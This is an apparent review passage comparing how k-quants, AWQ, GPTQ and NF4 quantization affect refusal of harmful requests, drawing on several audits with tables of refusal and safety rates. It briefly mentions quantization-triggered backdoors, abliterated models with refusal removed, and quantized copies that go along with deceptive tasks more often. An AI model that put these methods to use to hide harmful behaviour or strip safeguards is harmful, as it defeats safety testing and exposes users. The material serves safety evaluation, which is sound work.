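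To save space, llama.cpp rounds the eight scales and eight minimums to 6 bits each. Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a reference page from a company that makes software for running models, lists the contents of a finished super-block. It has 128 bytes of codes, 12 bytes of 6-bit scales and minimums, and two 16-bit numbers that convert the scales and minimums back to their real size. Apart from the codes, this adds up to 128 bits. NF4 without double quantization also uses 128 bits for every 256 weights, but these hold only four scales.

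Six bits allow only 64 values, so this second rounding is coarser than the one in NF4. The largest scale in the super-block sets the range for all eight, so a sub-block with much smaller weights than its neighbours may get a scale that is several per cent off.

### The search for a scale

Round-to-nearest derives the scale directly from the largest weight. Q4_K treats that kind of calculation as a starting point and looks for something better. For each sub-block, llama.cpp does the following:

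1. It divides the range from the lowest to the highest weight into 15 equal steps, rounds the weights and calculates the error.
2. It repeats the rounding with slightly larger and smaller steps, as if the range held anything from 14 to 16 of them.
3. For each attempt, it keeps the codes fixed and calculates the scale and minimum that fit the original weights best. This amounts to drawing the best straight line through the pairs of code and weight.
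4. It keeps the attempt with the smallest error.

After doing this for all eight sub-blocks, it rounds the scales and minimums to 6 bits. It then rounds the original weights again, using the rounded scales and minimums that the file will store.

The error in these steps is a weighted sum of squares:

Σ *vᵢ* × (*wᵢ* − *ŵᵢ*)²

Without calibration data, *vᵢ* is the weight's absolute value plus the root mean square of its sub-block, so errors on large weights count more than errors on small ones. This is only a rough guess at importance. When Lin and colleagues tested whole channels, weight size was a poor guide to which channels mattered.

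The same four weights show what the search can do. For simplicity, all four count equally here, and the scale and minimum stay at full precision:

| Stage | Codes | Restored weights | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range divided into 15 steps | 15, 0, 7, 5 | 0.700, −0.330, 0.151, 0.013 | 0.00165 |
| After the search | 14, 0, 6, 5 | 0.702, −0.327, 0.114, 0.041 | 0.00005 |

The starting grid reproduces the highest and lowest weights exactly but fits the two middle weights poorly. The search produces a 14-step grid that fits the middle weights better, but leaves code 15 unused and introduces tiny errors at both ends. The result is nearly perfect largely because the example has only four weights, and two adjustable numbers can fit four weights much more closely than they can fit 32.

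The gain is smaller in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Egashira and colleagues measured an average distance between original and restored weights of 0.00096 with NF4 and 0.00058 with Q4_K, about 40% less. The reduction in Qwen2.5-3B was similar. The comparison is approximate because these averages leave out some weights that the researchers held fixed for other reasons, including the highest and lowest in each Q4_K sub-block.

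The search chooses values to keep the restored weights close to the originals, regardless of the inputs. Unlike GPTQ, it cannot adjust one weight to offset the effect of another weight's error on the layer's output.

Someone who controls a model's training can exploit rounding so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. The comparisons of methods here cover models that were not trained to do this.

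### The S, M and L recipes

A Q4_K_M file stores some of the model in types other than Q4_K. The suffixes S, M and L (small, medium and large) show how much of the model the recipe stores in a type with more bits. The common 4-bit recipes are Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M, and the L suffix appears only at 3 bits.

Q4_K_M uses Q6_K for the output layer, about half of the attention value matrices, and about half of the feed-forward down-projection matrices. The value matrices produce the information that attention carries from one token to another, and the down-projection matrices turn a feed-forward layer's intermediate numbers into its output. Nearly everything else is in Q4_K. For Llama-3.1-8B, llama.cpp's *quantize* gives an average of 4.89 bits per weight, which implies that about a fifth of the weights have 6-bit codes.

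According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, a good mixture can reduce the quantization error considerably while adding few bits. *Quantization imrovements for k_quants* changed the smaller recipe, Q4_K_S, to use Q6_K for the same two kinds of matrix, but only in the first two layers. The Llama-2 file grew by less than 1%, from 3.563 to 3.592 gigabytes, and perplexity fell from 6.004 to 5.914.

Nobody chose the value and down-projection matrices for extra bits with refusal in mind. If refusal depends heavily on them, Q4_K_M protects it only by coincidence. If refusal depends more on other matrices, the extra bits protect it less than the perplexity figures would suggest.

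Unlike a typical GPTQ copy, Q4_K_M also rounds the output layer, to 6 bits, and the embeddings, normally to 4. Users can override any of these choices with the quantize tool, which has a "pure" option that stores every tensor (array of weights) in one type and other options that set the type of individual tensors. The standard recipes have also changed. During the development of k-quants, the convention was Q5_K for the output layer. Two files with the same name can therefore contain different mixtures of types if they come from different versions of llama.cpp.

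### What an importance matrix changes

K-quants can also use calibration data, through an optional file called an importance matrix. llama.cpp includes a program that computes this file by running a text dataset through the model and recording the average squared input for each channel of each layer. Apart from a constant factor, these averages are the diagonal entries of the matrix *H* that GPTQ uses. The importance matrix leaves out the off-diagonal entries, so k-quants can't use it to compensate for rounding errors the way GPTQ does.

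The llama.cpp code change *Add ability to use importance matrix for all k-quants* made these numbers available to every k-quant type, including Q4_K. The weighted sum of squares above now includes them, so an error on a weight that is multiplied by large inputs counts for more, and the search adjusts the scale and minimum to reduce it.

If the weight 0.12 in the example is multiplied by inputs ten times as large as those for the other weights, its error counts a hundred times as much, because errors are weighted by the squared input. The codes stay at 14, 0, 6 and 5, but the best scale and minimum shift slightly. The error on 0.12 falls from 0.006 to 0.0002, while the errors on the other three rise to between 0.006 and 0.009. In a real sub-block, such a shift would often change some of the codes as well.

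AWQ and the importance matrix have a similar purpose, but AWQ multiplies whole channels before rounding, while the importance matrix changes how llama.cpp scores each candidate scale. The two can be used together. Qwen describes applying AWQ's scaling to a model and then converting the result to GGUF.

An importance matrix doesn't change the file's type or its bits per weight. Making one takes an extra step, which many builders skip. llama.cpp's documentation marks the option as "highly recommended", but its basic example produces a Q4_K_M file without one. Files made with and without a matrix can have the same name, so a user can't tell from "Q4_K_M" alone whether calibration text influenced the weights.

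### The four methods side by side

The table describes each method as people commonly use it. AutoAWQ, in the last column, is an older package for making AWQ copies, and Ollama is a popular program for running GGUF files.

| Method | Level spacing | Use of data | Error compensation | Mixed precision | Usual software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Even, with a scale for each row or group | Needs calibration text | Yes, by adjusting weights it has not yet rounded | Linear layers at 4 bits, embeddings and output layer usually at 16 | GPTQModel, LLM Compressor; AutoGPTQ for older copies |
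| AWQ | Even, after multiplying important channels | Needs calibration text to choose the multipliers and clipping | No | Linear layers at 4 bits, other parts usually at 16 | LLM Compressor; AutoAWQ for older copies |
| NF4 | Uneven, closest together near zero | None | No | Linear layers at 4 bits, other parts usually at 16 | bitsandbytes, usually through Hugging Face's Transformers library |
| K-quants (Q4_K_M) | Even within each sub-block of 32, with an adjustable minimum | None by default; importance matrix optional | No, but a search fits each scale and minimum to the weights | Mostly 4 bits, with the output layer and some other matrices at 6 | llama.cpp, Ollama |

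## The case that AWQ and GPTQ lose refusal where k-quants keep it

The most direct evidence that the format matters comes from Kadadekar's audit of June 2026. The audit was mainly meant to test whether developers can skip refusal tests once they have checked a quantized model's text quality, but it also compares formats because it ran many copies through the same tests. The AWQ and GPTQ copies refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals, while the common 4-bit k-quant refused nearly as many as the originals.

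Kadadekar's research project, Banterhearts, published three technical reports in April 2026 with details that the paper omits. The safety report, *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), states that it has not been formally peer reviewed and that its findings are preliminary. The same caution applies to the other two.

### Six models, 51 copies

The audit covers six models with about 1 to 8 billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Kadadekar tested 40 GGUF copies of these models at seven levels: unquantized 16-bit weights (FP16), Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. The two largest models had no FP16 GGUF copy. The audit also includes six GPTQ builds and five AWQ builds. The sixth AWQ build failed because AutoAWQ can't process phi-2, whose attention and feed-forward steps run in parallel.

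Each of the 51 copies received the same 220 harmful prompts, 100 from AdvBench and 120 written as jailbreaks. The models always chose the most likely next token, and replies were limited to 256 tokens. A separate set of 735 prompts, including summarization, question-answering and coding tasks, measured quality.

Kadadekar counted refusals with a keyword program that looked for about 15 typical refusal phrases, and with a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, that labelled the replies. The two methods often gave different results, so it matters which one a figure comes from.

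### What counts as hidden danger

Kadadekar labels a copy "hidden danger" if its quality score (BERTScore) drops by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate (the keyword count) drops by at least 10. The label is "near-hidden danger" if quality drops by up to 5 points with the same minimum drop in refusal.

All the AWQ and GPTQ builds made from the Llama models, phi-2 and Mistral meet the definition of hidden danger, which makes seven of the eleven. The table shows the change in refusal rate, as counted by keywords, in percentage points.

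| Model | Baseline refusal rate | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6% | −3.2 | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% | −10.0 | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% | −4.1 | −24.5 | −47.7 |
| phi-2 | 58.6% | −3.6 | no build | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | −1.4 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | +1.4 | −14 | −19 |

The two Qwen2.5-1.5B builds also lost refusal, but they fell outside the category because an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Their BERTScore dropped by 13 to 14 points.

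Every AWQ and GPTQ build refused less than the Q4_K_M build of the same model, by about 11 to 65 points. Neither method was consistently worse. GPTQ lost 23 points more than AWQ on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but AWQ lost slightly more on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral.

Banterhearts estimates that the refusal test could reliably detect changes of 18.3 points or more. Eight of the eleven losses exceed that. The other three, in both Mistral builds and the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-7B, would not be convincing individually. Chance is a less likely explanation for refusal falling in all eleven builds.

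### The judge's count

The judge also found large losses, although most were smaller than the keyword count suggested. These are the judged refusal rates for the four smaller models:

| Model | 16-bit | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| phi-2 | 70.0% | 72.7% | no build | 41.9% |

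Across all six models, the largest change in judged refusal under Q4_K_M was a 2.73-point increase, on phi-2. The largest decrease was about 1.4 points, on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The largest judged changes are 56.8 points under AWQ and 51.4 under GPTQ. Both are bigger than any loss in the table, so they must come from the two 7B models. Mistral is the more likely source, because the keyword program missed most of its refusals even before quantization, so its keyword count could not fall much.

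Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) reports that the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B lost exactly 10.00 points of keyword-counted refusal, while its BERTScore fell by only 0.89. By the paper's definition, this build should count as hidden danger, but Kadadekar doesn't list it. The judge classified all of its replies as refusals, as it did for the original model, so quantization probably changed only how the model worded its refusals. Still, the claim that no Q4_K_M build is hidden danger depends on whether the rule includes a value exactly on the threshold.

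### Three-bit k-quants against four-bit AWQ and GPTQ

Q4_K_M stores more bits per weight than AWQ or GPTQ, which could explain some of its advantage. Banterhearts also compares AWQ and GPTQ with Q3_K_S, which it lists at about 3.5 bits per weight. If refusal depended only on the number of bits, Q3_K_S should lose more refusals than either 4-bit method.

By keyword count, the Q3_K_S build refused more often in all eleven comparisons. On Llama-3.2-1B, it refused 80.0% of the harmful prompts, compared with 31.8% for AWQ and 25.5% for GPTQ. On phi-2, it refused 56.4%, compared with 3.2% for GPTQ. This is the best evidence in the audit that something other than compression is responsible for the lost refusals.

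The comparison is harder to interpret on Llama-3.2-3B. Its Q3_K_S build refused 95.0% of the prompts by keyword count, compared with 76.4% for the original. Banterhearts attributes the rise to a degraded model that refuses indiscriminately or produces text that happens to match the keywords. Under either explanation, the higher rate is not evidence that the build preserved the original's refusal behavior.

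Some models also lost refusal under k-quants at lower bit widths. Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points in Q3_K_S and Qwen2.5-7B lost 12.3 points in Q2_K, and both counted as hidden danger. Mistral in Q2_K counted as near-hidden danger. These losses were much smaller than the worst ones under AWQ and GPTQ.

### Changes in how refusals begin

Quantization also changed the wording of the refusals. The most common opening was "I can't assist with" in the original Llama-3.2-1B and "I can't fulfill that" in its GPTQ copy. In phi-2, the most common opening changed from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify", which starts to carry out the request.

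Copies that lost more refusal generally had more varied openings. Kadadekar found a correlation of −0.78 between the change in the refusal rate and the change in the share of distinct openings. The audit turns this into a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It measures four changes from the baseline:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the proportion of distinct openings
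- how evenly the refusals are spread across openings
- the average length of a refusal

The index scales each change to between 0 and 1 and sums them, giving more weight to those that correlated more strongly with lost refusal. A score below 0.10 means low risk. All ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger copies scored above 0.10, as did every AWQ and GPTQ build. The index rated 23 of the 45 non-baseline copies low risk.

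Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cut-offs using the same copies that the index then classified. Refitting the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but this doesn't test the choice of features or cut-offs. The proportion of distinct openings alone would have identified nine of the ten. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the index before using it on other models, and using it only to decide which copies need a full safety test.

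### A second judge

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies from all 51 copies and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.873. Agreement was 91.1% on the AdvBench prompts and 86.1% on the jailbreaks. The most common disagreement was over harmful content with a disclaimer. Claude labelled 371 such replies as compliance that the first judge had labelled partial refusals. Claude's stricter labels would therefore tend to increase the measured loss of refusal.

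This check is useful because Claude labelled replies from both the original models and the AWQ and GPTQ builds, whereas Banterhearts had switched judges partway through the project. Qwen2.5-7B labelled the first batch of GGUF copies, and Gemma later relabelled those of the two 7B models but apparently not those of the two small Llama models. The Llama rows in the table above therefore seem to compare one judge's labels for the original with another's for the AWQ and GPTQ builds.

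Kadadekar also reports that none of the ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger copies changed category under Claude's labels. This is hard to reconcile with the first judge's results. By Gemma's or Qwen's count, the three k-quant copies in this group lost only 3.6, 3.6 and 8.4 points of refusal, below the 10 that the definition requires. The categories come from the keyword count, so "no change" can't mean that all ten copies would qualify on any judge's labels. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of the smaller models would still qualify, since each lost more than 16 points by the judge's count, so using a judge, if anything, increases the contrast between the formats.

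Both judges are language models, and no humans labelled the replies. Kadadekar acknowledges that the judges could make the same mistakes, particularly on harmful answers that come with a disclaimer, and suggests having people check the replies on which the judges disagreed.

### How Kadadekar made the builds

In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), Kadadekar made the AWQ builds with AutoAWQ 0.2.9 and the GPTQ builds with AutoGPTQ 0.7.1, using each tool's default 4-bit settings and a group size of 128. The calibration data was 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and contained no chat conversations or refusals.

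These are common choices, so the results are relevant to many files that people download. But the audit includes at most one AWQ and one GPTQ build of each model. It can't show whether another calibration text or group size would have preserved more refusal, or how much two builds with the same settings would differ. Banterhearts lists future tests with other group sizes and with calibration sets that include refusals.

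### Where the baselines came from

The baseline was the 16-bit GGUF copy for four models and the 8-bit Q8_0 copy for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, because Ollama offered no 16-bit version of those two. Banterhearts notes that using an 8-bit baseline could hide some of the total loss, but the effect is probably small because an 8-bit copy is usually very close to the original.

A more serious problem is that Ollama ran every GGUF copy, including the baselines, while Hugging Face's Transformers library ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds. An AWQ or GPTQ build therefore differs from its baseline in both its weights and the software that runs it, while a Q4_K_M build differs only in its weights. Banterhearts states that the study doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the software.

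The quality results suggest that more than the rounding changed. The 16-bit phi-2 answered 8% of a set of school science questions correctly, and its GPTQ copy answered 71%. Rounding weights doesn't add knowledge of science, and Banterhearts attributes the jump to the format of the answers, which the scoring program often couldn't read from the original but could from the GPTQ copy. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved by more than 30 points on the same questions under both methods. Differences in how the two programs present a prompt to the model could cause such jumps and could also affect refusals.

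BERTScore is hard to interpret for the same reason. It rose by more than 8 points in both the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B. The quality scores came from separate prompts, so the rise can't be explained, as Banterhearts' safety report suggests, by the builds giving long, fluent answers to harmful requests where the original gave short refusals. The format-selection report treats the gains as artefacts and points out that the GPTQ build's output was more repetitive, with repeats making up about 15% of its four-word sequences, compared with 0.4% for the original.

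The audit therefore can't attribute the whole difference to AWQ and GPTQ, although none of this shows that the loss of refusal is an artefact. Running the 16-bit originals through Transformers on the same 220 prompts would settle much of the question. Kadadekar ran 16-bit copies in Transformers for a separate study of the models' internals, but the published refusal losses still use the Ollama baselines.

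### From a ban to a test

Kadadekar's advice on AWQ and GPTQ became milder between the technical reports and the paper. The strictest version is in Banterhearts' safety report, which tells developers never to use either format where safety is critical and to convert the model to Q4_K_M or higher instead. It argues that developers lose little by switching, because AWQ and GPTQ save only 0.1 to 0.2 gigabytes over Q4_K_M on models with fewer than 3 billion weights. The report overlooks that AWQ and GPTQ also suit the software many companies use to serve models on GPUs.

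Elsewhere, the same report rejects the two formats only as "blanket defaults". The other two reports, dated the same day, allow them after a safety test of the particular model. The paper keeps this milder position that developers must test AWQ and GPTQ builds directly, even if they score well on quality.

The evidence supports testing each build more than it supports banning the formats. A ban makes sense only if the formats themselves cause the loss of refusals, which the audit can't establish. Testing is sensible whether the cause is the method, the calibration text or the software. The paper also limits its conclusions to small models and single English prompts. It has no results for models with 13 billion weights or more, or for longer conversations.

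The advice on k-quants became stricter. In some places the safety report lists Q4_K_M as the recommended minimum, but in others it requires confirmation for each model. Kadadekar's paper makes Q5_K_M the "conservative review floor", the lowest level at which the audit rejected no builds, and still advises developers to review each model. One of the six Q4_K_M builds failed, so the paper doesn't give that level general approval.

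That build was phi-2, and it failed because its score on a truthfulness test changed by 11 points, improving from 39% to 50%. The test had only 50 questions, too few to reliably detect a change smaller than 27.7 points, and Banterhearts recommends ignoring truthfulness when choosing a format. The rejection is therefore not evidence that Q4_K_M weakens refusal, and by the judge's count phi-2 refused slightly more often in Q4_K_M than at 16 bits.

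## The case that no method is safest on every model

A quantization method may preserve refusal well in one model and poorly in another. This is plausible given how the methods work. AWQ, for example, protects the channels with the largest inputs, and those channels may matter more for refusal in some models than in others. Kadadekar's audit would support choosing a k-quant over an AWQ or GPTQ copy as a general rule only if its results held for every model.

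Showing that no method is safest on every model requires two methods whose ranking changes with the model. It isn't enough for losses to vary in size, because a method could lose 2 points of refusal on one model and 60 on another and still be the safest choice for both. The ranking of AWQ and GPTQ did change between models in Kadadekar's audit, but where AWQ did worse, it lost only 2 to 4 points more than GPTQ, far too small a difference to establish with 220 prompts.

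### A reversal between Llama and Mistral

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found a much clearer reversal. They quantized two chat models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, which had gone through safety training, and Mistral-7B v0.2, which they describe as unaligned. They made three 4-bit builds of each, using AWQ and two less common methods:

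- QUIK extends GPTQ. It keeps the most important weights at 16 bits and also rounds the activations.
- QuIP# first transforms each weight matrix to spread out unusually large values. It then rounds small groups of weights together, choosing each group's values from a table.

The researchers also made a new test, OpenSafetyMini, because they thought existing ones were too easy for recent models. They started with the 2,800 English prompts of an older benchmark, XSafety. For each prompt, they asked GPT-4o ten times to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to deflect or refuse. They dropped prompts that averaged below 50 and removed poorly written ones by hand, which left 1,067. A judge model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or an error, meaning gibberish or repetition.

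The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge labelled safe, with the change from the original in percentage points.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Mistral-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | | 84.8% | |
| AWQ | 89.5% | −3.6 | 83.1% | −1.7 |
| QUIK | 93.3% | +0.2 | 76.4% | −8.4 |
| QuIP# | 84.4% | −8.6 | 79.5% | −5.3 |

QUIK was the safest of the three methods on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. Compared with AWQ, it produced 40 more safe replies on Llama and 72 fewer on Mistral. Kharinaev and colleagues don't report significance tests, but both gaps exceed three standard errors in a rough calculation that treats the replies as independent, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

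Bit width didn't determine the ranking either. On Llama, 89.0% of replies were safe with 2-bit AQLM, another method that rounds groups of weights together. That was nearly the same as the 4-bit AWQ build and well above the 4-bit QuIP# build. On Mistral, the 2-bit AQLM build scored 77.9%, slightly above the 4-bit QUIK build.

### How far human labels support it

A safe reply isn't always a refusal, since some prompts have harmless answers. The measure also counts an incoherent reply as a failure, although it may not help anyone do harm. Kharinaev and colleagues showed how much these distinctions matter by having five people with linguistics degrees label replies from four versions of Llama. One version was "abliterated", meaning someone had removed the internal directions associated with refusal.

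| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Safe, by people | Unsafe, by people | Error, by people | Safe, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.6% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 93.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 78.8% | 13.5% | 6.3% | 84.3% |
| Abliterated, 16-bit | 58.7% | 37.0% | 1.5% | 63.3% |

In the 2-bit QuIP# build, the share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points, while the share of unsafe replies rose by 6.1. Errors made up nearly all of the remaining 5.7 points. A drop in the safety score can therefore be about twice as large as the increase in harmful replies, at least in a badly damaged build.

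People and the judge both rated the QUIK build of Llama about as safe as the original. The judge was more lenient than people on every version, especially the two least safe. The 2-bit build lost 8.8 points by the judge's ratings and 11.8 by people's. If the judge made the same kind of mistake on the other builds, it understated the differences between them, and that wouldn't create a false reversal.

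However, nobody labelled replies from the AWQ build or from any version of Mistral. The judge matched the human labels 92% of the time, and its 8% error rate is larger than the 3.6-point loss under AWQ. These errors matter little if they affect all builds equally, but confirming that would require human labels for the AWQ replies.

### Why QUIK changes places

AWQ did better than QuIP# on both models, so the reversal comes entirely from QUIK. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that QUIK did well on Llama because it keeps important weights at 16 bits, which may include those that matter for safety. They don't explain why the same protection failed on Mistral.

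The QUIK build of Mistral may simply have been a poor copy. On HotPotQA, a test in which the model answers questions using supplied passages, the original Mistral answered 71.8% of questions correctly, the AWQ build 70.8%, the QuIP# build 69.8%, and the QUIK build only 51.9%. A user who checked the QUIK build's general ability would probably have rejected it before testing how often it refused.

On Llama, by contrast, AWQ answered 67.2% of the HotPotQA questions correctly and QUIK 65.5%, compared with 68.4% for the original. A quality test would therefore have favored AWQ, the less safe copy, much as in Kadadekar's audit.

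The choice of prompts also mattered. On Llama, QUIK beat AWQ only on the harder set. On the older XSafety prompts, AWQ lost 16 safe replies out of 2,800 and QUIK lost 15, which is effectively a tie. On Mistral, QUIK did far worse than AWQ on both sets.

The order also reverses on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safe conduct, where QUIK beat AWQ by 2.1 points on Llama but trailed it by 6.6 on Mistral. This adds little support, because SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe option, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The abliterated Llama scored 73.9%, the same as the original, even though people judged more than a third of its replies to harmful prompts unsafe.

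The reversal shows that a ranking of 4-bit methods can depend on the model, but not that the ranking of GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and the k-quants does. The comparison included only AWQ from those four. QUIK is built on GPTQ, but its 16-bit weights take extra storage and its rounded activations add a source of error that ordinary GPTQ copies don't have. The comparison also used only one build of each model with each method.

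Kharinaev and colleagues published a journal version of the study in 2026. Abbas and colleagues list it among several studies that found that safety losses depended on the model and partly on the quantization method.

### AWQ and plain rounding on two Qwen models

In Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison of AWQ with a plain 4-bit format, the AWQ copy of the larger of two Qwen3 models complied less often on SORRY-Bench than the original, while the AWQ copy of the smaller model complied more often. The differences were only 11 prompts out of 300 and 16 out of 450, and chance could easily account for either. The study had no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and Agnihotri and colleagues warn that close results may be noise.

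Both models complied less with AWQ than with plain rounding, so this comparison is weak evidence for the view that no method is safest on every model. If anything, it suggests that AWQ is safer than plain rounding, at least within the Qwen3 family.

Even that conclusion calls for caution on the smaller model. Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of the plain copy's replies as incoherent, meaning that more than 30% of a reply's three-word sequences were repeats. For example, when asked for the meanest possible insult, the copy repeated that it was "not insinuating" anyone.

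Since the copy complied with 77.6% of the prompts, at least 88 replies must have counted as both incoherent and compliant. The copy complied with 94 more prompts than the original, and most of that increase could be repetitive text that the judge mistook for help. The share may be smaller, because a repetitive reply can still contain harmful content. The AWQ copy was much more coherent, with 7.6% of its replies classed as incoherent, against 3.1% for the original.

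On the larger model, the better method depended on the test. Agnihotri and colleagues ran 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. They gave the model five worked examples before each prompt, which made its answers more coherent but the test less like an ordinary chat.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests carried out (SORRY-Bench) | Deceptive behaviour (DeceptionBench) | Instructions followed (InFoBench) | Ordinary requests answered well (WildChat) |
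|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% | 62.3% |
| Plain 4-bit | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% | 57.7% |

AWQ followed fewer instructions than the plain format on InFoBench, a set of clear and harmless tasks. Its low compliance with harmful requests could therefore partly reflect a general loss of ability to follow instructions. But AWQ did better than the plain format on WildChat, which contains real users' requests, so this can't be the whole explanation. On DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with deceptive tasks, both 4-bit copies did worse than the original, and the plain copy did much worse.

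### AWQ on nine models

AWQ's effect on refusal seems to vary between models. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families, with AWQ for the 4-bit copies, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, AWQ lowered the attack success rate (the compliance rate) or left it unchanged. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

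In Kadadekar's audit, by contrast, all five AWQ builds refused less than their originals. The two studies used different models and prompts, and possibly different AWQ settings, so the model isn't the only possible reason they disagree. Still, Prasad and Pal's results make it hard to argue that AWQ always weakens refusal.

They conclude that 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. The other studies don't consistently support using a model's original safety as a guide. In Kadadekar's audit, the original Llama-3.2-1B refused every harmful prompt by the judge's count, but its AWQ copy refused 62.6%. Kharinaev and colleagues found that AWQ reduced safety more on Llama, the safer of their two original models, than on Mistral.

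Prasad and Pal's study can't be used to rank GPTQ against AWQ, because they used GPTQ only at 8 bits and AWQ only at 4. Any difference between their GPTQ and AWQ copies could come from the method or the number of bits.

They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At the highest temperature, their measure of how often a model's decisions changed reached 53%, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature mostly didn't worsen each other's effects. When two methods differ by only a few points, a single set of sampled replies could put them in the wrong order, so ranking methods at high temperature requires several replies to each prompt.

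### Earlier comparisons of GPTQ and AWQ

*Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong and colleagues (2024), tested compressed models on eight dimensions of trustworthiness before most of these results appeared. Abbas and colleagues summarize it as finding moderate quantization largely benign, while Agnihotri and colleagues cite it as showing that compression affects some aspects of alignment more than others. Later tests make the finding about moderate quantization less broadly reassuring. A model can seem trustworthy on average across eight dimensions and still refuse much less often than it did before quantization. Several of the largest drops in refusal since then have also occurred in models far smaller than those Hong and colleagues studied.

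Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at harmful requests. They made GPTQ and AWQ copies of Vicuna 13B, an older chat model, and tested them on their own benchmark, HarmLevelBench, using both experts and a judge model. Kharinaev and colleagues report that the quantized copies resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original, the opposite of what Kadadekar later found for the same two methods. Because the study tested only one model, it couldn't show whether a ranking of GPTQ and AWQ would hold for others. Newer work includes more recent models, but most of it leaves out one of the two methods or tests them at different bit widths.

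There were few other early studies. Kharinaev and colleagues reviewed six on quantization and safety or reliability, including the one by Belkhiter and colleagues. The other five measured properties such as toxicity, social bias, truthfulness and robustness to altered inputs, often with multiple-choice questions. A model can do well on all of these measures without refusing a harmful request.

### NF4 on eight small models

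The evidence on plain NF4 comes mainly from Abbas and colleagues, who tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights on the 520 AdvBench prompts. They loaded both the originals and the NF4 copies through Transformers and bitsandbytes, so the software stayed the same when the weights changed. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ comparisons, both changed.

The table gives the change in refusal rate, measured by a keyword program that the researchers corrected after finding errors in their first version. The last column shows how many prompts changed outcome in either direction.

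| Model | Change in refusal under NF4 (points) | Prompts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −4.0 | 4.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | 11.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.5 | 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | −6.2 | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | 0.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.2 | 2.7% |

The four losses in the SmolLM2 and Gemma models are statistically significant, and the other four changes are not. The average loss was 4.7 points, but the three SmolLM2 models account for 86% of it. Someone who tested NF4 only on Llama and Qwen would have concluded that it barely affects refusal.

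This is good evidence that the effect of a single method depends on the model. NF4 uses the same sixteen levels for every model and no calibration data, so differences in calibration data can't explain the variation. However, some of it may come from how often each model refused before quantization. SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama refused few harmful requests even at 16 bits, so their refusal rates could not fall much.

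The keyword program also overstated the average loss somewhat. After correcting its errors with human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that NF4 lowered refusal by 3.6 points and raised harmful compliance by 2.6. The other point of lost refusal went to replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. The researchers limited replies to 64 tokens, which might have cut some off before harmful content appeared, but longer replies from two of the models gave almost the same results. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the two, lost 18.8 points of refusal at both lengths.

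NF4 also changed how often the models refused safe requests. On the 250 safe XSTest prompts, the average refusal rate rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but refusals rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the same family. Neither had changed much on AdvBench. Kaya also found opposite changes with other 4-bit builds, where Llama-3.2-3B refused more benign requests written in jailbreak style and Qwen3-4B refused fewer.

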